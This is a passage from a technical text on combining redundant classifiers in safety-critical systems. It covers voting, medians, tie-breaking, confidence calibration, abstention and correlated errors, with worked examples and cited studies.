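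Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, varied this threshold for 50 runs of one language model on multiplication problems. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the questions the system answered from 61% to 88%. They also proved that raising the threshold never increases the share of all questions that the system answers correctly. A designer therefore has to choose the threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of an abstention. If the system must always answer, a stricter threshold only creates more undecided cases.

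### Three modules can name three classes

An odd number of modules guarantees a majority only if there are two possible results. Engineers often say more generally that an odd number prevents ties. *Decentralized On-line Task Reallocation on Parallel Computing Architectures with Safety-Critical Applications* (2019), for example, describes running an odd number of copies of each task so that equal numbers of copies can't agree on two different results. But with more than two possible results, three modules can choose "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", and five can split two, two and one, so the system still needs a plan for ties.

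Parhami shows that a hardware voter can hide the lack of a majority if it votes on each bit of a longer value separately. With an odd number of inputs, every bit has a majority even when no whole value does. For example, among the five values 110, 000, 110, 101 and 001, none has three votes, but voting bit by bit gives 100, which is not one of the inputs. If those bits are the code for a class, the system outputs a class that no module chose. When a whole value does have a majority, bit-by-bit voting returns it.

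The Boyer-Moore algorithm has a similar problem. It finds a majority in a single pass by discarding pairs of unequal values until only one value is left. If there is a majority, this is the majority value, but otherwise it can be any of the inputs, even one with a single vote. A second pass therefore has to count how many modules produced it. Parhami runs this check after passing the result on, so that the common case is fast, and undoes the computation if the check fails. This works when the computer can repeat the calculation, but not when a car has already started to brake based on the result.

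Having more classes also helps, because two wrong modules may choose different wrong classes. Suppose there are ten classes and a wrong module is equally likely to choose any of the nine wrong ones. Three independent modules at p = 0.9 then give these results.

| | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Right majority | 97.20% | 97.20% |
| Wrong majority | 2.80% | 0.33% |
| No majority | 0% | 2.47% |

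Most of the errors have become ties, which the system can detect. *Performance advantage of combined classifiers in multi-category cases* likewise finds that combining classifiers helps much more with many classes than with two, as long as the errors are independent for each kind of input. Real classifiers tend to confuse particular classes with each other, so a realistic figure for independent modules is between 0.33% and 2.8%. Modules that make the same mistakes can do worse than 2.8%, as a later section discusses.

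### Majority and plurality

A plurality vote outputs the label with the most votes, even if that is less than half. If five modules split their votes 2-1-1-1, the first label has a plurality but no majority. With two or three modules, plurality and majority voting are identical, because a label needs at least two votes to lead, and two votes are a majority. A three-way split among three modules is a tie under either rule.

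The distinction is easy to miss because researchers who work with language models usually say "majority voting" when they mean plurality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines majority voting as taking the most frequent answer and notes that it can succeed even if each run is right only 30% of the time. This requires the wrong answers to be spread over many alternatives. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that, with enough independent runs, the right answer only needs to be more common than the most common wrong one.

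Three modules benefit much less from having their wrong answers scattered. At p = 0.3, at least two of them are right on only 21.6% of inputs. Scattering turns many of the remaining cases into ties instead of errors, but it doesn't produce more right answers, so the break-even for two-out-of-three voting, measured by the share of right answers, is still 0.5.

Results for groups with an even number of models can depend heavily on how the experimenter scores ties. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) compared group votes among 30 language models with each group's best individual model on 356 multiple-choice questions.

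| Group size | How Kim scored ties | Groups in which the vote beat the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | As wrong | 0% |
| 3 | As wrong | 9.98% |
| 4 | As wrong | 0% |
| 4 | Left out the tied questions | 8.50% |
| 4 | Used plurality | 4.52% |

The figure for pairs has to be zero if a tie counts as wrong. A pair is then right only when both models are, so it can't be right more often than the better model. The zero for groups of four comes mostly from how two-two splits were scored, so it isn't evidence that adding a fourth model removes the benefit of voting. The figure for triples is low because the models in a group had unequal accuracies and often made the same errors.

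With many votes, the tie rule matters less. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) used 50 answers per question and broke ties in favor of the lowest-numbered class. Choosing at random among the tied classes instead changed its main measure by at most 0.009. By comparison, with two modules at p = 0.9 and two classes, the tie rule decides 18% of all inputs.

### The median for numerical outputs

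A module that estimates a distance or a speed outputs no class label to vote on. For such estimates, the counterpart of the majority vote is the median, the middle value after sorting. For single bits the two are the same, because sorting an odd number of zeros and ones puts the majority value in the middle.

Suppose three modules estimate the distance to an obstacle as 30.1, 29.8 and 400 metres. The mean is 153.3 metres and the median is 30.1. If the third module had output 4,000 metres, the mean would be 1,353.3 and the median would still be 30.1.

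If one module out of three is wrong, the median always lies within the range of the two correct values. When the wrong value is outside that range, the median is the correct value closer to it. When the wrong value is inside the range, it is the median, but it is no further from the truth than the less accurate of the two correct values. If only one module is correct, the median ignores it, just as a majority vote does. For example, if the correct module outputs 30.1 metres and the other two output 400 and 410 metres, the median is 400 metres.

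Unlike a vote, the median always gives an answer. Outputs of 5, 30 and 400 metres have a median of 30, although no two modules agree. A system that should abstain in such cases needs a tolerance, the largest difference at which two values still count as the same. Parhami points out that two values can each agree with a third within the tolerance without agreeing with each other. With a tolerance of 0.01, the value 2.020 agrees with both 2.010 and 2.022, but those two differ by 0.012. The designer therefore has to decide whether two agreeing pairs are enough, or whether all the values in the majority must agree with each other.

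A voter also needs a rule for choosing the output value. Parhami adds two outliers, 2.102 and 2.122, to those three values. The median of all five is 2.022. Without the outliers, the median is 2.020 and the mean is 2.017. Differences this small seldom matter for a distance in metres, but two systems that apply different rules to the same outputs won't match exactly.

Two values have no middle one, so their median is usually defined as their mean. If two modules output 30.1 and 400 metres, the median and the mean are both 215.05 metres, which is far from both estimates.

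## Breaking a tie between disagreeing models

When a vote ends in a tie, the system needs a tie-breaking rule. It can follow the most confident model, average the probabilities, follow a model the designer chose in advance, take whichever action would do less harm if wrong, or abstain. The best choice depends on how often each rule would pick the right answer when the models disagree, and on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with a fallback.

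### The five options

A tie can be broken by following the most confident model, which needs no extra data and always gives an answer. In *Combining Multi-level Contexts of Superpixel using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), three networks each assign an image patch to one of eight classes, and a tied vote goes to the prediction with the highest score. The rule works if models are usually more confident when they are right.

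Averaging also takes the models' second choices into account. Designers sometimes treat averaging and following the most confident model as the same rule. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a three-model vote in which the most confident model settles a three-way split, but its formula averages the three models' probabilities. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026), on classifying digitised tissue slides, also averages all the models' predictions when they all disagree. It derives a confidence score from how evenly the result spreads over the classes, so the disagreement shows up as low confidence instead of being hidden by an arbitrary choice.

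Always using the label from a fixed favourite module breaks ties without comparing confidence scores, so a corrupted score can't win by being large. But with two modules, the second then has no effect on the output, because the system always outputs the favourite's label. With three modules, the favourite decides only when all three disagree. The most accurate module is the natural choice, as *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* suggests. In that paper's experiment, however, the favourite was the least accurate of the three networks, with 94.17% accuracy against 97.37% and 98.13% for the others, which puts majority voting at a disadvantage in the paper's comparison of voting rules. The experiment's weighted vote also favours one network, whose weight of 0.573 means it wins even when the other two agree against it.

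Taking the safer action requires a table of how much harm each mistake would do. The traffic-sign researchers rated mistakes from 0 (no safety risk) to 2 (a possible serious accident). Mistaking a "go right" sign for a 60 km/h limit is rated 0 and the reverse is rated 1, so if one model predicts each, the system should choose the speed limit. Confusing a 60 limit with a 120 limit is rated 2 in both directions, so the table doesn't show which choice is safer. The system can also weigh harm by probability. If wrongly choosing A does ten times as much harm as wrongly choosing B, it should choose A only if A is more than ten times as probable as B.

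Abstention avoids every error that a tie-breaking rule could make, and it can work with a single network. Lee and Vijayan (2025), in *Two out of Three (ToT)*, create two alternative predictions alongside a network's original one and use them to decide whether the network should answer. But abstaining is only safe if the fallback is safe. The traffic-sign paper lists giving no output as a failure, since a car might then not respond to a crucial sign.

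### What a tie-breaking rule adds to the error rate

Let q be the chance that the chosen output is right, given that the modules disagree. With two modules and two classes, the system gives out a wrong prediction either when both modules are wrong or when they disagree and the rule picks the wrong one:

accepted error rate = rate of shared errors + disagreement rate × (1 − q)

The earlier pair of independent modules at 90%, with 1% shared errors and 18% disagreements, gives these results.

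| What the system does with a disagreement | Accepted error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 1% | 82% |
| Follows the more confident module, q = 0.8 | 4.6% | 100% |
| Follows the more confident module, q = 0.5 | 10% | 100% |
| Follows the more confident module, q = 0.3 | 13.6% | 100% |

At q = 0.5, the pair is no better than one module, and at q = 0.3 it is worse. The break-even q is higher if one module is more accurate than the other. Independent modules with accuracies of 95% and 85% disagree on 18.5% of inputs, and the better one is right in 77% of those cases. Following the more confident module therefore beats using the better module alone only if q is above 0.77.

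Answering a tie is better than using a fallback only when (1 − q) × C is less than F, where q is the probability that the answer is right, C is the harm from a wrong answer, and F is the harm from the fallback. If q is 0.8, the fallback must do more than a fifth as much harm as an error to justify answering. For a car that can slow down and take another picture, the fallback probably does much less harm than that, so the car would do better to use it.

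With more than two classes, the two modules can predict different wrong classes. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts these cases separately, as wrong disagreement. The formula still works if its first term covers only the inputs on which both modules predict the same wrong class. But q then cannot reach 1 for any rule that must choose one of the modules' labels.

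The tie-breaking rule matters much less with three modules than with two. In the earlier ten-class example, three independent modules at 90% produced a wrong majority on 0.33% of inputs and no majority on 2.47%. A rule with q = 0.8 gives a total error rate of 0.82%, and a rule that is always wrong gives 2.8%. With two modules, the choice of rule could change the error rate by up to 18 percentage points.

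### Averaging two modules can amount to following the more confident one

With two modules and two classes, averaging probabilities and following the more confident module are the same rule. Suppose module A gives class 1 a probability of a, module B gives class 2 a probability of b, and both numbers are above 0.5. B then gives class 1 a probability of 1 − b, so the average for class 1 is

(a + 1 − b) / 2

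The averaged score for A's class is above 0.5 exactly when a is greater than b, so averaging picks the class of the more confident module. When the modules agree, both rules output the class they share. The two rules therefore give the same label for every input.

Averaging doesn't reduce the influence of an overconfident module in this case. If the right module has a confidence of 60%, the wrong one determines the result whether its confidence is 61% or 99.99%. The earlier bound for averaging probabilities leads to the same conclusion, because it is 1 for two modules and no probability can exceed 1.

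With three classes, the rules can differ.

| | Stop | Yield | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Module B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.425 | 0.30 |

Choosing the more confident module's label gives "speed limit", from module B. Averaging gives "yield", which neither module chose. "Yield" may well be the best guess, because both modules considered it plausible and each gave the other's choice only 5%. Averaging can therefore recover the right class even when both labels are wrong. But an assessor may reject a system that acts on a class no module chose. The averaged probabilities are also spread so evenly that they barely amount to a decision. Their entropy, the measure of spread that *When Foundation Models Disagree* turns into a confidence score, is 98% of the maximum for three classes.

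Three modules can all disagree only if there are at least three classes, so the equivalence never applies to their ties. If a third module gives the classes 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, all three disagree. The average still picks "yield" and the most confident module still picks "speed limit". The text and the formula in the e-commerce paper would give different predictions here.

### What makes confidence a poor guide

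A module is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 80% of the inputs for which it reports 80%. Suppose two calibrated modules disagree about two equally common classes, and their outputs are independent for each true class. If A reports a confidence of a and B reports b, the odds that A is right are

[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the odds are 9 ÷ 2.33, or about 3.9 to 1, so A is right 79% of the time. This is lower than A's reported 90% because B's disagreement is evidence against A.

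Calibration alone doesn't make q high. A module that is right on 90% of inputs and always outputs 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but two such modules are always equally confident, so q is 0.5. Confidence helps break ties only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that, on one hate-speech task, the confidence values of a model called Laya scored competitively on a standard measure of probability quality but separated its right decisions from its wrong ones poorly.

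Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It resembles q, but q compares two answers to the same input, while the AUROC usually mixes inputs. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), a small language model judged whether its own answers were true, and the AUROC over 192,512 answers was 0.47. The quarter of answers with the highest confidence were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all answers. The paper attributes this to the model's small size and the high randomness used to generate its answers, so it's an extreme case.

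Confidence is usually more informative than that. *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* (2025) compared ways of choosing among several answers from a language model. Always choosing the least confident answer scored 60.93, compared with 69.05 for choosing at random. Choosing the second most confident answer scored 68.98, no better than random, so the benefit of using confidence came partly from avoiding the least confident answer.

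A model can make most of its errors at high confidence even when its confidence is informative. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text contains false or unsupported statements. One of them, gpt-6-sol, reported at least 90% confidence for 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its errors. Its confidence was still informative, because its remaining decisions were about three times as likely to be wrong. But if ties were broken by choosing the more confident model's answer, gpt-6-sol's answer would usually be chosen over that of a model that tends to report lower confidence, whether or not gpt-6-sol was right.

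Putting the modules on the same scale reduces this problem. The simplest way is temperature scaling, which divides a module's logits by a constant T, as in the earlier correction for logit averages. It doesn't change the module's label, but it can change which module wins a tie. With two classes, logit leads of 4 and 3 give confidences of 98.2% and 95.3%, so the first module wins. If the first module is overconfident on test data and needs T = 2, its confidence falls to 88.1% and the second module wins.

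However, the correction may not suit every kind of input. In the hallucination study, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the main group of models' overconfidence, while the choice of model accounted for only 15%. On one type of hallucination, another GPT-6 model was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 55% and 95%. A designer should therefore measure q separately for each kind of input the system will receive.

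Unfamiliar inputs are especially hard to correct for, because the designer has no test data for them. Pitale, Abbaspour and Upadhyay (2024), in *Inherent Diverse Redundant Safety Mechanisms for AI-based Software Elements in Automotive Applications*, describe a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in which the car's system did not recognise a white trailer against a bright sky and did not become noticeably less confident. They conclude that neither softmax nor temperature scaling, which works through softmax, can serve as a redundant safety mechanism by itself. One alternative they describe is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags inputs that it can separate from the rest in a few steps. It can examine the input directly, so it doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence.

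Faulty training data can also lead the majority to outvote a correct model. In *Harnessing Explainability to Improve ML Ensemble Resilience*, Chan, Gujarati and colleagues trained three traffic-sign networks on data in which they had made 30% of the labels wrong. On one picture of a slippery-road sign, two networks chose "dangerous curve left" and outvoted the third, which was right. All three had confidences below 50%. The researchers then examined two of the networks on 30 low-confidence mistakes. In most cases at least one of the two was right, but neither its confidence nor a measure of how similarly the networks used the pixels cleanly separated these cases from those in which both were wrong.

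### What a broken module does to the rule

A hardware fault can push q close to zero. If module B gets stuck on "speed limit" with nearly 100% confidence, a system that follows the more confident module outputs "speed limit" for almost every image and would be much safer with module A alone. A system that abstains on disagreement would give no answer for most images, which is inconvenient but makes the fault obvious.

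The choice can also depend by accident on how the code compares the confidences. Suppose the instruction is "if B's confidence is greater than A's, choose B, otherwise choose A". Any such comparison with an undefined value (NaN) is false, so the system chooses A when B outputs NaN, which is right, but also when A outputs NaN. Rounding can also favour A. In the bfloat16 format, every probability above about 99.8% becomes exactly 1, so if both modules are more confident than that, their confidences are equal and the system chooses A. Doran and Reif noticed a rule of this kind in one of their digit classifiers, whose software chose the earlier digit when two had the same score.

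One compromise is to follow the more confident module only when its lead is large, which works well if the modules are calibrated. If one reports 99% confidence and the other 60%, then by the formula above, the first is right 98.5% of the time. But a broken module also tends to produce a large lead, so the system would follow it when it most needs to abstain.

The rail-track detector in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lowers its confidence when its networks disagree. Three networks each mark the pixels that belong to the train's track, and one of the detector's combining rules outputs the marking from the most confident network. The system then multiplies that network's confidence by the average overlap between the three markings, and the train slows down or stops if the result is below 0.56. For example, a confidence of 0.95 and overlaps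 of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 give 0.54, so the train slows down. Even if a broken network had a confidence of 1, the train would slow down or stop if the average overlap were below 0.56.

The developers chose 0.56 because the curves for average accuracy and availability crossed there. This choice gives a point of accuracy the same value as a point of availability, which a railway operator might not accept. Average accuracy is also an indirect measure of safety because it doesn't show how often the system misses the track in a dangerous way.

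### Pairs of people who follow the more confident member

Psychologists have tested the same rule on people, and the results show how far q can fall even when nothing is faulty. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had participants answer two-choice questions alone and state their confidence. He then paired them on paper and took the more confident member's answer to each question. Before comparing the confidence ratings, he adjusted them so that habitually confident people's answers weren't always chosen.

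In one experiment, participants had to spot which of two displays contained an odd item. In another, they judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and Koriat deliberately included pairs that fool most people.

| Percentage of right answers | Member with the better overall score | Other member | More confident member | Less confident member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd item | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
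| Lines, when most people are right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Lines, when most people are wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |

Following the more confident member was more accurate than either member alone on ordinary questions and less accurate than either on misleading ones. The figures also allow an estimate of q, because the gap between the last two columns equals the disagreement rate times 2q − 1. Koriat found a correlation of 0.02 between the members' decisions, which fits independent errors. If the errors were independent, q was about 0.63 when most people were right and 0.28 when most were wrong, so a q of 0.3 is realistic for misleading inputs.

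Koriat's explanation is that confidence reflects how consistently the available clues support an answer. Since people share most of their clues, they are more confident in popular answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. For example, he expects the more confident of two people to be wrong about whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney. Networks trained on the same data may similarly share misleading clues, but his figures come from people and can't be used to predict q for any particular pair of networks.

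He also asked the same people the line questions twice, a week apart, and took each person's more confident answer. The two answers were much more alike, with a correlation of 0.63, and the more confident one had a smaller advantage. On ordinary line and shape questions, that advantage was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for pairs of different people. This suggests that confidence is less useful for choosing between two runs of one model than between two different models.

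Discussion doesn't solve the problem. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015), real pairs first answered alone and then agreed on a joint answer. Talking improved their answers to ordinary questions more than the confidence rule did, but it worsened their answers to misleading questions, and they became more confident in their mistakes. In *The Psychologist*, Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel commented on the earlier study and asked whether any cue could reveal which kind of question a group is facing. Without such a cue, there is no way to know when to switch to the less confident member.

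### Choosing by margin, and when that is provably robust

A variant of the rule follows the module with the largest gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, call this a max-margin ensemble. With two classes, the gap is twice the confidence minus 1, so the most confident module also has the largest gap. With more classes, the two rules can pick different modules. For example, module A, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, is more confident than a module with 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45, but module A's gap is 0.05 and the other module's is 0.15.

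Yang and colleagues studied whether such a system keeps its answer when someone slightly changes the input. They call a prediction r-robust if it stays the same for every change smaller than r, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and changed images. For an equal-weight average of N modules, let M be the sum of their margins for the correct class against a rival, and let ∇M be its gradient, which describes how M responds to small changes in the input. The prediction is r-robust if, for every rival,

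‖∇M‖ ≤ M/r − βrN

The left side is how fast the total margin can fall as the input changes in the worst direction. The term M/r is how fast the margin would have to fall to reach zero at distance r. The last term allows for the gradient changing along the way, and β limits how quickly it can change. Large margins help satisfy the condition, as do module gradients that point in different directions, because they partly cancel in the sum. The condition for a max-margin ensemble of two modules has a very similar form.

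Ordinary networks have a β too large for this to be useful, so the researchers smoothed their systems by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the most common output. They then calculated certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a system is right and provably stays right for every change smaller than r. The results are for three modules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

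| | r = 0 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 68.9% | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| Three modules, largest margin | 71.4% | 36.2% | 23.9% |
| Three modules, average | 71.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% |

Choosing by margin was almost as good as averaging, but neither improved much on a single module. Training the modules to have large margins and dissimilar gradients raised certified accuracy at r = 1.5 to 30.4% when choosing by margin and 30.3% when averaging, so how the modules differed mattered more than the rule for combining them. Yang and colleagues also found, in a theoretical comparison, that choosing by margin is more robust than averaging when attacks on one module usually work on the others, and less robust when they don't.

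This is good evidence for choosing by margin when all the modules work and an attacker can change the input only slightly. It doesn't apply to a broken module, which can output the largest possible margin for a wrong class even when the input is unchanged.

### What abstention bought in two experiments

Doran and Reif counted how often pairs of their digit classifiers were right, wrong or undecided on the 10,000 test images. They also added the scores of some pairs, which always produces an answer. Network A in the table is one of their convolutional networks, the type usually used for images. Network B differs from A only in the precision of its internal signals, and network C is a simpler, fully connected network.

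| | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 99.58% | 0.42% | 0% |
| A and B, undecided if they disagree | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |
| A and B, scores added | 99.63% | 0.37% | 0% |
| A and C, undecided if they disagree | 98.23% | 0.19% | 1.58% |

Abstaining halved network A's errors and left 46 images undecided. Adding the scores can't change the answer when both networks agree, so the difference between the second and third rows comes entirely from those 46 images. The sum got 30 right and 16 wrong, which is a q of 0.65. For the other two pairs of convolutional networks, q was 0.57 and 0.76. These are small samples from overlapping pairs, but they suggest that adding scores was only modestly reliable for settling disagreements, even when the networks were over 99% accurate. At q = 0.65, abstaining is worthwhile if an error is more than about three times as bad as a fallback.

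Pairing A with the weaker network C removed only two more errors but more than tripled the undecided cases. A had been right in 135 of the 158 disagreements, so a weak second module mostly triggers unnecessary fallbacks. Doran and Reif also let a single network abstain when its two highest scores were close, but this reduced its errors only slightly and increased the undecided cases.

Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, got a much larger reduction in errors from a cascade of three road-sign classifiers that uses trained rejectors instead of a vote. A rejector is a separate network that estimates whether a particular classifier will classify a given image correctly. If the estimate is above a threshold, which the researchers set above 0.9, the system uses only that classifier's prediction. Otherwise the image goes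 to the next rejector and classifier, which the researchers trained with the images that earlier rejectors had rejected. If all three rejectors reject the image, the system abstains.

| Result on 12,630 images | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Cascade | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Cascade without the final rejector | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

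The cascade made about a fifth as many errors as the first classifier and gave slightly more right answers. It was right on 89% of the images it answered. Rejecting the rest was sensible because, according to the published counts, forcing the third classifier to answer the 3,533 rejected images would have added 412 right answers and 3,121 wrong ones, so q was only 0.12. All three classifiers were wrong on 2,047 of these images, so no rule for choosing among them could have helped.

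These gains came from weak classifiers. The three networks in the other traffic-sign experiment were right on 94% to 98% of images from the same collection, which leaves far fewer errors for a rejector to catch. The cascade also loses some of redundancy's protection against hardware faults. The first classifier answered 58% of the images with no check by another classifier. Its rejector receives the image but not the classifier's output, so if a fault corrupted that output, the rejector would let it through.

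## Which rule makes fewer errors, and when the models err together

Averaging makes fewer errors in some cases, and voting in others. A simple model of three modules shows when each is better, and how much of the benefit of combining their predictions depends on the modules erring at different times.

### The same three modules under both rules

Suppose there are two classes and each module outputs a logit difference d, the correct class's logit minus the other's. Across inputs, d has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the three modules' values are independent. A module is wrong when d is below 0, which is one standard deviation below the mean, so each module is wrong on 15.9% of inputs.

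The vote is wrong when at least two modules are wrong. With e = 0.1587, the earlier formula gives

3e² − 2e³ = 0.0755 − 0.0080 = 0.0675

or 6.8%. The average of the three values also has mean 1, but its standard deviation is only 1/√3, or 0.577. Zero is now 1.73 standard deviations below the mean, so the average is wrong on 4.2% of inputs.

Averaging makes fewer errors than majority voting because one strongly positive value can outweigh two slightly negative ones. The reverse, where one strongly negative value outweighs two slightly positive ones, is much rarer because the Gaussian is centred on a positive value.

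Now suppose a fault corrupts each module independently on 5% of inputs, replacing its score with a huge negative number. One corrupted module is enough to make the average wrong. All three modules are intact with probability 0.95³, or 0.8574, and the average still makes its usual errors on those inputs:

0.1426 + 0.8574 × 0.0416 = 0.1783

In a majority vote, a corrupted module adds only one wrong vote. Each module's error rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1587 = 0.2007, and the formula gives an error rate of 10.5% for the majority vote.

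| | No corruption | 5% corruption per module |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 15.9% | 20.1% |
| Majority vote | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Average of logits | 4.2% | 17.8% |

The 17.8% error rate is for unbounded scores. If the same differences are converted to probabilities before averaging, numerical integration gives an error rate of about 13%, which is still worse than the vote. The healthy modules aren't confident enough, since a difference of 1 corresponds to a confidence of 73%, just below the earlier bound of 75%.

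A corruption rate of 5% is far higher than hardware faults alone would normally cause. In this example, the vote makes fewer errors than the logit average once the rate exceeds about 1.2%. This break-even rate falls quickly as the modules become more accurate. With a mean of 3 instead of 1, and without corruption, each module errs on 0.135% of inputs, the vote on about 5.5 in a million and the average on about one in ten million. A corruption rate of two in a million then makes the average worse than the vote.

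### Which error distributions favour which rule

Occasional huge errors are an extreme case of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which values far from the centre are much more common than in a Gaussian. In *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, Kittler and Alkoot (2003) compared voting with adding the modules' scores, which picks the same class as averaging them. They assumed two classes and equally strong modules whose estimation errors are independent and identically distributed. They proved that the sum always beats the vote if those errors are Gaussian, but in simulations with heavy-tailed errors, the vote could win. Their experiments on real data broadly agreed with these results, although the real classifiers only partly met the assumptions.

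The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that the average of three independent values has exactly the same distribution as a single value. If d has a Cauchy distribution centred on 1 with a scale of 1, each module is wrong on 25% of inputs. The average of three modules is also wrong on 25%, while the majority vote is wrong on 15.6%.

Averaging has an advantage over voting when the modules are unequal. In *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, Alkoot and Kittler simulated pairs of modules whose true probabilities for one class were 0.7 and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.9, and added random errors to them. Averaging performed equally well for all three pairs because their mean probability is the same. Voting got worse as the gap widened, because a module with a true probability of 0.5 votes almost at random. Alkoot and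 Kittler don't explain how they settled ties, which are common with two modules, so the size of the effect may not carry over to three.

### Comparisons on trained networks

*R-Net* (2025) reports a very large advantage for averaging over majority voting. It combined three networks with different architectures to detect colorectal cancer in images. Averaging their probabilities classified 98.23% of the images correctly, compared with 88.85% for majority voting.

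These figures call for some caution. Averaging made 27 errors, which implies about 1,525 test images. Voting made 198 errors, which would be 13% of those images, but the reported rate is 11.15%. The errors are false positives and false negatives, so there are presumably two classes, and the rules can differ only when one network outweighs the other two. One correct network must therefore have outweighed two wrong ones on more than 9% of the images. That could happen if two of the networks were weak and gave low-confidence predictions, but it would be surprising with three good networks.

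In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained groups of five networks on two tasks. In one task, all five networks saw the same handwritten letter. In the other, each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The researchers trained some groups with a penalty for shared errors, and a heavy penalty made several networks very inaccurate.

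| Task and training | Accuracy of single networks | Probabilities summed | At least three of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, no penalty | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Letters, heavy penalty | 39–91% | 90% | 64% |
| Digits, no penalty | 70–82% | 89% | 82% |
| Digits, heavy penalty | 17–75% | 79% | 22% |

The rules were equally accurate on letters when the networks were equally good and made mostly the same errors. Averaging was far better when some networks were weak, and in the bottom row it beat even the best single network. The last column slightly understates voting's accuracy, because with more than two classes a plurality of two votes can also be right. The weak networks were probably also unsure, so they added little to any wrong class. A broken module certain of a wrong class would have distorted the sum much more.

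### How good or bad a vote can be when errors are dependent

The formula 3p² − 2p³ holds only if the modules err independently. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, dropped that assumption and derived the lowest and highest possible accuracy. For three voters that are each right with probability p, the limits are

(3p − 1)/2 ≤ accuracy of the vote ≤ min(1, 3p/2)

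Both limits follow from counting votes. The three modules cast an average of 3p right votes per input. A right majority needs two, so the vote is most accurate if every right majority has exactly two right votes and every wrong majority has none. Its accuracy is then 3p/2, or 1 if p is above two-thirds. The vote is least accurate if every right majority has three right votes and every wrong majority has one, since the extra right votes don't change the result. If x is the share of inputs with a right majority, then 3x + (1 − x) = 3p, so x = (3p − 1)/2.

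When each of three modules is right with probability p = 0.6, the accuracy of a majority vote can range from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 0.648 if the modules are independent. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways in which three modules can each be right on six inputs out of ten. The table shows the best, the worst and one other. In each, the inputs that only one module gets right are divided equally among the three modules, and those that exactly two get right are divided equally among the three pairs.

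| Modules that are right | Best | Worst | Another pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Exactly two | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Inputs the vote gets right** | **9** | **4** | **8** |

The vote beats independent modules in 12 of the 28 patterns and is worse than a single module in five. These counts don't show how often each pattern occurs in practice.

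The last two columns of the table look identical to anyone who tests the modules in pairs. In both, any two modules are right together on four inputs, wrong together on two and split on four. Yet the vote is right on 40% of the inputs in one case and 80% in the other. The difference comes from the inputs on which all three modules are wrong. If s_AB is the share of inputs on which A and B are both wrong, and s_ABC the share on which all three are wrong, then with two classes

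error rate of the vote = s_AB + s_AC + s_BC − 2 × s_ABC

This is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for the worst pattern and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the other. Correlations between pairs therefore aren't enough, so an assessor of a three-module system should record all three results for every test input.

If three modules each err on 1% of inputs, their majority vote can err on anywhere from 0% to 1.5% of inputs. If their errors were independent, the vote would err on 0.03%. So three modules can do worse than one, but they can also do better than independent modules if each tends to be right when the others are wrong. Kuncheva and colleagues call this negative dependence, and found that the greatest gain requires the same amount of it in every pair of modules.

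### Why neither rule repairs a shared error

If all three modules prefer the same wrong class, both voting and averaging fail, because every module scores that class above the correct one. Abstaining on disagreement doesn't help, because the modules agree. If only two modules share the error, the vote is still wrong, and averaging is right only if the third module favors the correct class by more than the other two combined favor the wrong one.

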